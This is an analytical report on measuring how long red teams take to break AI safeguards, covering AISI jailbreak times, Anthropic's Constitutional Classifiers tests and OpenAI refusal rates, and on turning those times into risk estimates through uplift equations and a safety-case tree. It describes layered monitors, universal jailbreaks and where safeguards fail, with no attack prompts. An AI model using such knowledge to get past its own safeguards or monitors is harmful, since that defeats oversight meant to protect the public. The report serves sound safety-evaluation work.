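Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, reviewed much of the work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008. He classified each method by what it was meant to quantify, what it assumed and how it had been validated. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had seldom tested their methods against data from systems in operation or compared them with one another. They had also taken many assumptions from fields such as reliability theory and economics without good evidence that these hold when someone is attacking a system.

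Verendel uses "weak hypothesis" to mean one that lacks support, rather than one that experiments have refuted. The model by McQueen and colleagues is a good example. They acknowledge that exploits are not spread evenly over vulnerabilities, although their formula for P₁ requires an even spread. They also acknowledge that they had not tested whether the number of exploits represents an attacker's skill.

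The security specialist Adam Shostack thought that Verendel had set the standard too high. In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he called the claim that numbers can correctly represent security "overly broad". He said he would object to the same claim about health, even though many aspects of health can be usefully measured. His point is fair for blood pressure, which doctors trust because studies have linked it to later illness. Attack times would need similar evidence that systems with longer measured times suffer less harm in use, and none of the studies described here establishes that.

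Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson's *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (2012) compared 18 ways of estimating a system's security with the times of 34 successful attacks. The estimates used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, and the attacks came from an international cyber-defence exercise with more than 100 participants. The scores alone did not accurately represent the time to compromise. Estimates that used more of the data did better, and those that considered only the most severe vulnerability were less promising. The sample is small and covers only successful attacks, so it provides little evidence about systems that were still uncompromised when the exercise ended.

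These efforts have not solved the wider problem of measuring security. Pendleton and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the problem "stubbornly remains open", and Böhme was still trying to explain in *Guarantees in Security* (2024) what fundamentally prevents reliable statements about the security of software.

### Comparisons under one attacker model

A model can compare two systems more reliably than it can estimate absolute times, because some errors affect both systems in the same direction. McQueen and colleagues, who compared a system before and after an upgrade, assumed that an expert attacker has 450 exploits ready, a number nobody measured. If the true number were 225, their formula would give 4.1 days before the upgrade and 4.7 after it, an increase of 16%. With 900 exploits, the times would be 1.8 and 2.7 days, an increase of 50%. The upgraded system is better in every case, but the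 size of the improvement depends on the assumed number of exploits.

The choice of measure matters even more. The same upgrade removed 86% of the serious vulnerabilities that a scanner had found across the system, but only 42% of the known vulnerabilities on the weakest component. McQueen and colleagues also considered an "open door" model, in which a determined attacker gets in as easily through one known vulnerability as through many. Under this model the upgrade achieved nothing, because 11 vulnerabilities remained. They rejected the model as too pessimistic but conceded that it has some merit for a highly skilled attacker set on one target.

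Password security offers a more successful example of measurement. Pendleton and colleagues describe a measure that counts the guesses a particular cracking program needs to recover a password, and they consider password strength one of the better-understood areas of security measurement. Anyone can rerun the program, so two researchers can obtain the same count. But cracking programs follow very different strategies, and a password that outlasts another against one program may fall sooner to a different one. Pendleton and colleagues therefore advise considering several programs when the defender does not know which one an attacker will use.

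## How long do red teams take to break AI safeguards?

Published times for breaking AI safeguards range from ten minutes to several thousand hours. These times come from people attacking working systems, unlike most of the attack times researchers have calculated for computer networks. However, an hour can represent very different work from one test to another.

Most of the times in this section come from AISI's December 2025 trends report and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, adds an attack that AISI carried out before the model's release. Anthropic reported the largest totals in 2025, from two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations with a model in real time to catch harmful content.

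| System | Date | Tester | What counted as a break | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model A | Released 2024–25 | AISI | Universal jailbreak, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Broken with a publicly known attack |
| Unnamed model B | Released six months after A | AISI | Universal jailbreak, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Broken with a new attack |
| One provider's recent model | Reported 2025 | AISI | Universal jailbreak, biological misuse | 30 minutes | Broken |
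| Another provider's recent model | Reported 2025 | AISI, according to *State of Jailbreaks* | Universal jailbreak, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Broken |
| One model, two kinds of request | Reported 2025 | AISI | Universal jailbreak | 5 hours (biological), 10 minutes (other) | Broken for both |
| Open-weight model | Reported 2025 | AISI | Universal jailbreak | 20 minutes | Broken |
| Well-defended closed model | Reported 2025 | AISI | Universal jailbreak | 5 hours | Broken |
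| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | AISI, according to OpenAI | Universal jailbreak, malicious cyber requests | 6 hours | Broken; OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
| Constitutional Classifiers, first programme | Reported 2025 | Anthropic's red teamers | Universal jailbreak | Over 3,000 hours in total | None found |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public demonstration | 2025 | Members of the public | Universal jailbreak | About 3,700 hours in total | One found |

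AISI did not name the systems, so the five-hour entries may all describe the same model. In these comparisons, AISI stopped timing only when a jailbreak extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's red team broke model A in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. That time doesn't include the work somebody else did to invent the attack. Breaking model B took seven hours, including the time the team needed to develop a new attack.

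Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate of how long an expert would have needed to prepare to misuse model A, since anyone could have used the same public attack. But it is a poor baseline for judging how much stronger the later safeguards were. Suppose model A's developer had blocked only that attack, and the red team had then needed three hours to invent another. That single fix would have increased the time eighteenfold, and model B would have lasted a little over twice as long as model A instead of forty times as long.

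The testers' jailbreak for model B succeeded on 89% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the public attack on model A, so they did not save time on model B by settling for a much weaker attack.

The attackers probably also had better tools and more experience by the second test, so the increase in hours may understate the improvement in the safeguards. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. The public attack causes an error in the opposite direction, and it's impossible to tell from the published figures which error is larger. Each attack time also comes from a single evaluation, so nobody knows how much it would vary if the team started again. Davies acknowledges that attack time is a rough measure and says his team is working on better ones.

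Expert hours also leave out most of the work that computers do. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes four experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) who used their own software to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot, which eventually gave them forbidden information about a biological weapon. If experts spend an hour preparing such software and then run it overnight, the log records one hour of expert time, although the model has been under attack for perhaps ten. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so human hours may become an even smaller part of attack effort.

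### Why the times differ so much

Davies's team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its safeguards against other harmful requests. AISI explains that developers sometimes add monitoring models for one category only. They can also block a category more firmly when it has few legitimate uses, because this affects fewer ordinary users. A developer can therefore accurately report that its model resists biological misuse while people are posting its harmful answers on other topics on social media. A safety case about fraud or cyberattacks could not use the five-hour figure as evidence.

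For the same category of request, red teams took about thirty minutes to break the safeguards on one recent model and about five hours on a recent model from another provider. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort and money each company has put into its defences, and to which systems the company protects with its best safeguards.

AISI ran a public competition with the security company Gray Swan and compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Many people had expected more capable models to resist better, because they thought such models would understand a harmful request well enough to refuse it however an attacker phrased it. Since the relationship is weak, a developer has little reason to assume that a more capable successor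 will take as long to break as its predecessor did, and has to test the new model.

The results for GPT-5.5 are consistent with AISI's explanation. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards over several releases, and AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests, compared with ten minutes for non-biological requests on the unnamed model. However, the two models may come from different companies, and AISI does not state which non-biological requests it used.

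Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to safeguard. AISI took twenty minutes to break the safeguards on one such model. Anyone who has the parameters can remove the model's trained refusals with few resources, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls. Investment in safeguards has made much less difference for these models, although AISI sees early promise in removing harmful material from the training data.

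### GPT-5.5: a measured time for safeguards that then changed

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards against cyber misuse of GPT-5.5. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity for a second monitor, which assesses the model's response and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI may also review accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and restrict or ban them.

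AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts over many turns. The Indian Express also reports that AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same test.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. The published time of six hours therefore applies only to the safeguards before these changes. The changes may well have made the model harder to break, but the result doesn't show how long it would take to break the safeguards users faced.

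OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside red teamers, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks they had found. In its biological tests, sustained expert attacks got past the model's own training, but the monitoring system identified the serious cases and the final safeguards blocked them. These results are useful for checking that the repairs worked, but they don't establish how long an attacker would need to find a new attack.

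Six hours is also short compared with the time the model could save an attacker. In a separate test of GPT-5.5's abilities, AISI had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts. If an attacker could reuse the jailbreak and leave the model to work alone, each attempt would save an average of two expert hours, so three attempts would make up for the six hours the jailbreak took. This estimate is generous, because the simulated network had no active defences and the model began with access to it. But the example illustrates why a safety case should compare the time an attacker loses to the safeguards with the time the model would save.

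### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Red teamers spent much longer on Anthropic's tests. In the first programme, they spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. In a later public demonstration of a different version of the system, participants spent about 3,700 hours and found a universal jailbreak.

The 3,700-hour total combines the work of everyone who took part, including those who failed, so the successful attack may have taken far less than the nearly two years one person would need to work that many hours full-time. If 370 people each spend ten hours on a system and one of them breaks it, the total is 3,700 hours, but nobody has worked more than ten and the system might have lasted less than a week. A developer can use the total to estimate how much combined effort its safeguards can withstand, but to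 estimate how soon after release someone will break them, it also needs the number of attackers and the hours they work each day.

Dividing the total by the one universal jailbreak gives a mean time to breach of 3,700 hours, over 500 times as long as AISI needed for model B. The classifiers were probably not 500 times stronger than model B's safeguards. AISI's red teamers look for jailbreaks professionally, while a public demonstration is open to beginners as well as experts. Independent attackers also tend to try the same things, as Littlewood and colleagues pointed out in 1993, so the later hours of a public test may go largely to attacks that others have already tried.

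AISI may also have inside help. When it tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some guardrails, and internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so they could test others separately. Such help should shorten the attack, as drawings of a safe do for the people who test it. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break under these conditions has therefore given better evidence of its strength than one that takes an outsider the same time.

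The 3,000 fruitless hours also don't mean that the classifiers had no weaknesses for experts to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that his team worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, found and reported a number of attacks, and helped fix them.

The version in the public demonstration failed and the earlier one did not, but the results are too close to show that the later version was weaker. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour programme would still have a 44% chance of finding none. The people and conditions also changed between the tests, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the versions alone.

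### Refusal rates instead of times

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI led with a refusal rate. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

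A refusal rate is the share of a given set of attacks that fail, while time to compromise is how long someone takes to find an attack that works. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the refusal rate would determine how many attempts an attacker needs on average. That would be about 12 against Astra and 2.4 against Sol. Ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against Sol. Even a refusal rate above 90% can therefore be weak protection against someone willing to try ten times.

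The 91.5% rate cannot be converted into a number of hours without further measurements. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from refusals and some requests may fail however often they are repeated. A single success also achieves much less than a universal jailbreak. The rate covers only the model's own refusals, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers.

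OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Plotting this success rate against n gives a version of Littlewood and colleagues' security function R(e), with effort measured in attempts. This curve is more useful to a safety case than a single refusal rate because it shows how quickly protection declines as attackers persist. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, so the curve describes only one layer of the defence.

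Comparisons between models can also depend on how the attacks were produced. In a separate test, OpenAI used fixed prompts from attacker models that were told to jailbreak its earlier models. OpenAI says the earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. If similar prompts produced the 59% for Sol, part of Astra's lead comes from how OpenAI selected them. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

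OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Nobody can yet place Astra's 91.5%, GPT-5.5's six hours and the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public demonstration on the same scale.

### Times for attacks carried out by the model

Some published times measure how long a model takes to break into other software, rather than how long red teams take to break the model's safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra needed 29 hours to develop a working attack on a hardened browser. The browser lacked some of the protections in its public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Astra also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

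Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a similar test on a later model. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median took about 15 hours and cost $168. The tested models lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have.

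The times in these tests indicate what a misuser could gain after getting past the safeguards. The fastest run is easy to confuse with a safeguard time because it took about as long as the six hours AISI's experts needed to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. When these test times fall, the potential uplift rises, and a developer needs stronger safeguards to keep the residual risk the same. AISI's failed prediction is also a reason for caution about expert judgement. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", although AISI had designed the test.

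### What developers and testers concluded

OpenAI judged both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra safe enough to release. Its internal safety advisers found that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", even though AISI had broken an earlier configuration in six hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and promised a round-the-clock programme to investigate and respond to new jailbreaks.

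Neither public account specifies what attack time or refusal rate would have been too low, or how much expected harm would have been too high. Readers can see the evidence and the conclusion, but not how OpenAI got from one to the other. That reasoning may exist in unpublished form, since OpenAI says that an internal report informed the decision on Astra and that the public summary leaves out details that could help attackers. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to take the central inference on trust.

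OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also makes a more modest claim, that Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol. Refusal rates and red-team results can support this kind of comparison fairly well if both models face attacks that were not chosen to defeat one of them.

AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. The delay lasts months and applies to society as a whole, so the hours one expert needs for a jailbreak do not determine its length.

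The buffer may depend more on open-weight models than on how long the best safeguards last. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) report cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, and in 2026 AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capability for two recent open models. If attackers can strip an open model's safeguards in twenty minutes, a patient misuser can wait for an open model with the abilities they want. Raising the time needed to break the closed model's safeguards from seven hours to seventy would still stop people who were unwilling to wait, but it would not delay the release of a comparable open model.

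Google DeepMind was more cautious about inferring safety from attack difficulty. It acknowledged in 2025 that more research was needed on how the difficulty of getting harmful help from a model relates to overall risk.

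## How is a red-team time turned into an estimate of risk?

To estimate risk from a red-team time, an analyst has to combine it with figures for how often people will attack and how much damage they would do. In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds within the attacker's time budget × harm per success

An attacker's time budget is how long they are willing to keep trying before giving up. Suppose 50 people a year try to use a model for fraud. Each has a 4% chance of succeeding within their time budget, and each success costs the victims $200,000. The expected harm is then $400,000 a year, and safeguards that halved the chance of success would reduce it to $200,000. The red team's hours help to estimate the 4%, but not the number of people who will try.

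### The terms a red team does not measure

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this product to each kind of cyberattack separately, subtract the harm they would expect without AI, and add up the differences. Their starting figure for global cybercrime damage without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which the paper uses as a lower bound. An analyst who started from the reported losses would get a baseline about thirty times lower for the same attackers and safeguards. Anterola and colleagues chose most of their other values themselves, as illustrations, and want to replace them with better evidence, including audited measurements of how well safeguards perform.

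If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, its chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages at 80% each, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time, and a safeguard that halves the chance at one stage halves the total. The safeguard has less effect if the attacker has another way through that stage. If two independent methods each work half the time, an attacker who tries both gets through 75% of the time. A safeguard that cuts one method's chance from 50% to 10% lowers the stage's chance only to 55%, but a red team that tested just that method would find a fivefold improvement.

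In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the number of attempts by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI could raise both of these factors, as well as the chance of success and the damage per attack, and that no single factor dominated. They also asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on each factor for one kind of attack. The estimates varied much more for the numbers of attackers and attempts and for the damage than for the probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while an estimate of the number of attackers can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even so, a red team seems to provide evidence about the probabilities, on which experts already disagree least.

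Estimates of biological risk can be very uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The estimate is 0.15% without advanced AI assistance, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, it would rise to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. The top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

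A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several hypothetical capabilities. The two studies define the event differently, but in both, AI raises the estimated risk five- to sevenfold. Forecasters may therefore agree more on how much AI changes a risk than on the size of the risk, although they may also be relying on the same few arguments.

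How much AI helps people in a test is also a poor guide to how much it raises the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future laboratory trial in which AI made participants five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

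### From a red team's log to a cost curve

A single attack time is also too little information for the middle term, because most serious harm would require many answers from the model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), treats this as a problem of choosing what to measure, so that a developer can set a limit for a given level of risk. It recommends the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, as one path among several. They use the evasion cost curve, which relates the time an attacker spends evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests the model fulfills.

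To obtain the curve, experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of causing the harm, in about the proportions someone misusing the model would need. The staff who build the safeguards do not see these requests, so they cannot tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but it has to show that it trains the model to refuse the milder requests as thoroughly as the real ones.

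Each red teamer then tries to get the model to fulfill the requests, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Red teamers may resubmit an answer every five minutes, and they move on to another request once the score is high enough.

The result is a separate curve for each tester. Suppose one tester gets nothing for seven hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and has thirty answers by the eighth hour. Another gets one answer every seven hours. Both have a time to first break of seven hours, but after a 40-hour week the first tester has all the answers and the second has five.

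If the developer banned its testers, they would spend much of the test opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer tell testers when they would have been banned and add a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team measures the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers cannot use. If a tester fulfils ten requests in 20 hours, would have been banned twice, and each new account takes 15 hours, the curve shows ten requests at 50 hours, 30 of which come from the second team's measurement.

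The hypothetical developer also trains its safeguards against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole request set before the first repair, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The developer's experts believe that a novice could not use more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer also makes repairs after every three fulfilled requests. With repairs like these, attackers may have to repeat work they would otherwise do only once.

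Finally, the developer combines the curves and extrapolates them, using a probability distribution to preserve the differences between testers. The extrapolation can cover a long period because a test may last days while a misuse attempt may last months.

### The four equations

The uplift model by Clymer and colleagues converts the cost curve into expected damage. It uses the following quantities:

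| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| T | An attacker's time budget, a random variable with density f_T(t) | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
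| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| r | Number of requests made so far | A variable |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, a random variable | The safeguard evaluation |
| p_post(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with the guarded assistant | Equation 4 |

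R is the expected damage per year in a given situation, and U is the uplift of the guarded assistant:

(1) U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

(2) R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

(3) R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals run from zero to infinity. They average the chance of success over all the time budgets that attackers might have.

The published version of equation 2 has p_pre where p_none belongs. This must be a misprint, because R(none) would then be the risk from an unguarded assistant. Any safeguard that slowed attackers would make the uplift negative, which would imply that releasing the assistant had reduced risk.

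Equation 4 contains the only quantity that comes from the safeguard evaluation. It describes an attacker who makes the same progress as one who faces no safeguards, but later. Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards makes ten requests a week, so 50 requests take five weeks. If evading safeguards for those 50 requests adds 15 weeks, the novice's chance of success at week 20 is the same as it would have been at week 5 without safeguards.

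### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real model or threat. Suppose there are 20 misuse attempts a year, and the chance that an attempt has succeeded by week t is

p(t) = 0.10 × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

The parameter τ sets how quickly an attacker's chance of success, p(t), rises with time, and even an attacker with unlimited time has only a 10% chance of success. Attackers' time budgets are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 weeks. Averaging p(t) over these budgets gives 0.10 × 10/(10 + τ), so with 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes a year is 20/(10 + τ).

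Let τ be 20 weeks with the unguarded assistant and 190 weeks with no AI. The safeguards can then slow the attacker in several ways:

| Situation | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant (τ = 190) | 0.10 | none |
| Unguarded assistant (τ = 20) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Safeguards quadruple all the time needed (τ = 80) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Safeguards cost seven hours for every request (τ = 55) | 0.31 | 0.21 |
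| Safeguards cost seven hours once | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Quadrupling all the time needed cuts the number of successes by two thirds. To see the effect of the extra seven hours per request, suppose again that a novice makes ten requests in a 40-hour week, or one every four hours. Each request then takes 11 hours instead of four, so τ rises from 20 to 55 weeks and the number of successes falls by more than half.

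If the attacker has to spend the seven hours only once, the safeguards reduce the risk by less than 2%. Seven hours are 0.175 of a working week, and the chance that an attacker gives up within that time is 1 − exp(−0.0175), or 1.7%. The other attackers continue as if there were no safeguards, because with an exponentially distributed time budget they have as much time left on average as they had at the start.

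The increase in AISI's red-team time from ten minutes to seven hours would also reduce this risk by about 1.7% if attackers had to spend the extra time only once and worked as fast as AISI's experts. A novice who needed ten times as long would spend 70 hours, and the risk would fall by 16%. A one-off obstacle would have to take 11 weeks, or about 440 hours, to reduce the risk as much as the safeguards that quadruple all the time needed.

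These results depend on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. If the mean time budget were one eight-hour day, a one-off delay of seven hours would stop 58% of attempts. But Clymer and colleagues count only efforts of more than two weeks as misuse attempts, which excludes such casual users. The example includes shorter attempts for simplicity. If every budget were at least two weeks and the mean stayed at ten, the same delay would reduce the risk by 1.6%.

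The risk also depends on how much the safeguards slow different attackers. Suppose half of them find a published jailbreak immediately and lose no time, while the other half need seven times as long for everything. The safeguards still multiply the time needed by four on average, but the expected number of successes is 0.40 instead of 0.22. A developer that used only the average of its testers' times would underestimate the risk by almost half.

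How an attacker's total effort grows with the number of harmful answers matters more than the time to the first universal jailbreak. A safety case needs evidence of whether the hundredth harmful answer takes as much work as the first, and a test that ends when the red team finds a universal jailbreak does not measure this.

### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the equations:

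1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they occur evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would make to an unguarded assistant.
6. Novices aim to get a fixed number of requests fulfilled each day and gain little from any more.

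They say that some of these assumptions are false, but not which ones. They add that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. For example, the developer would set the daily number of requests to the highest number that could help an attacker at any stage.

The assumption that AI affects risk only by changing the time an attack takes looks false for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues found that AI could also affect the number of attempts and the damage, but Equations 2 and 3 use the same a and D whether or not the assistant exists. Suppose only 10 people a year would try without AI, and the guarded assistant encourages another 10. With the safeguards that quadruple all the time needed, the assistant then adds 0.17 successes a year instead of 0.12. Using a high value of a in both equations does not fully correct this, because part of the increase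 cancels when the developer subtracts one risk from the other.

The expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, even if the attempts are not independent. Sharing a discovery does change the expected number if it makes other attackers faster, because their cost curves then change. If the discovery also attracts new attackers, the number of attempts is no longer fixed.

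The assumptions about requests are doubtful when an attacker has found a universal jailbreak. An attacker who expects a fix within a day has good reason to collect as many answers as possible immediately and use them over the following months. The attacker may also skip requests that the safeguards block well and look for that information elsewhere.

Very strong safeguards can also make the equations understate risk. If safeguards multiplied all the time needed by ten in the worked example, τ would be 200 weeks, longer than with no AI at all, and the equations would give fewer successes with the assistant than without it. A real attacker would probably stop using an assistant that wasted so much time, so a developer should treat the uplift as zero rather than claim that the assistant reduces risk.

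*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticizes the same kind of multiplication in terrorism risk analysis because it does not adjust for correlations among the terms. Suppose half of all attempts have a 1% chance of success and would do $10 million of damage, and the other half have a 9% chance and would do $90 million. Multiplying the averages gives $2.5 million per attempt, but the expected damage is $4.1 million. AI misuse could have the same pattern if the most patient attackers are also the most skilled and the most ambitious. D is a constant in the uplift model, so a developer would need to run the model separately for different groups of attackers to account for this.

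Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that attackers can investigate before they commit. They describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some level. A more patient attacker can set a higher level, so nobody can estimate the chance of success without knowing how the attacker decides. A misuser could similarly spend an afternoon testing a model's safeguards and begin a long project only if the safeguards fail. An average that assumes time budgets are independent of the safeguards would then give the wrong chance of success for the attempts that take place.

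### Where the red team's claim sits

The equations are one part of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues organize the whole argument as a tree of claims, in which the indented claims support the one above them:

- **C0:** The assistant does not raise a given class of risk above the threshold.
  - **C1:** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
  - **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
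    - **C2.1:** The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    - **C2.2:** The evaluations give a conservative bound on the risk one month ahead.
      - **C2.2.1:** The main red-team evaluation does not overstate the safeguards.
      - **C2.2.2:** The same is true of the separate evaluations, such as the ban test.
      - **C2.2.3:** The uplift model gives a conservative estimate of the current risk.
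      - **C2.2.4:** The uplift model also bounds the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
    - **C2.3:** The estimated bound one month ahead is below the threshold.
  - **C3:** The safeguards stay in place and remain effective.

The red team's hours enter the argument at C2.2.1, three levels below the claim that the assistant is safe enough. Four claims also support C2.2.1: the requests are representative, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, the testers are more capable than novices, and the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Establishing all of this would not give a developer an estimate of risk, because C2.2.3 also depends on a, D and the time budgets. The only evidence offered for C2.2.3 and C2.2.4 is expert assessment.

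The argument also depends heavily on C1. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If the assistant could also give dangerous help to a trained specialist or a well-funded group, C1 would be false. The red-team result would still be a valid measure of how well the safeguards resist novices, but C0 would no longer follow from it.

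The tree makes it easier to locate a mistake. A reader who thinks the developer has underestimated the number of attackers can challenge C2.2.3 without disputing the hours the red team logged. If the final safeguards differ from the tested ones, as happened with GPT-5.5, a reader who learns this can challenge C2.2.1 and doesn't need to know anything about attackers.

### Is an uncertain model better than none?

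Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. In their example, the developer repairs the deployed safeguards only every 24 hours, so an attacker who needed two answers might finish before any repair. Bans that follow repeated suspicious requests might also come too late, and almost the whole cost curve would then be irrelevant.

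If a class of risk contains many routes to harm, no set of requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is particularly easy to get help with. If attackers cannot get the model to help with that task, they probably cannot get it to help with the others. The developer still has to justify this inference with experiments or expert judgement.

They defend the model by arguing that an uncertain one is "generally more helpful than no model at all". Murray and colleagues argue similarly for publishing their estimates, although they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is harder with a general statement that the risk is low.

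The worked example supports this defence up to a point. The reduction from a one-off obstacle depends only on its length and the mean time budget. A developer could be wrong by a factor of ten about each of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success, and still learn that seven hours hardly matter to people who plan to spend months. The relative effect of quadrupling all the time needed doesn't depend on a or D either, because both cancel when the developer divides one risk by the other.

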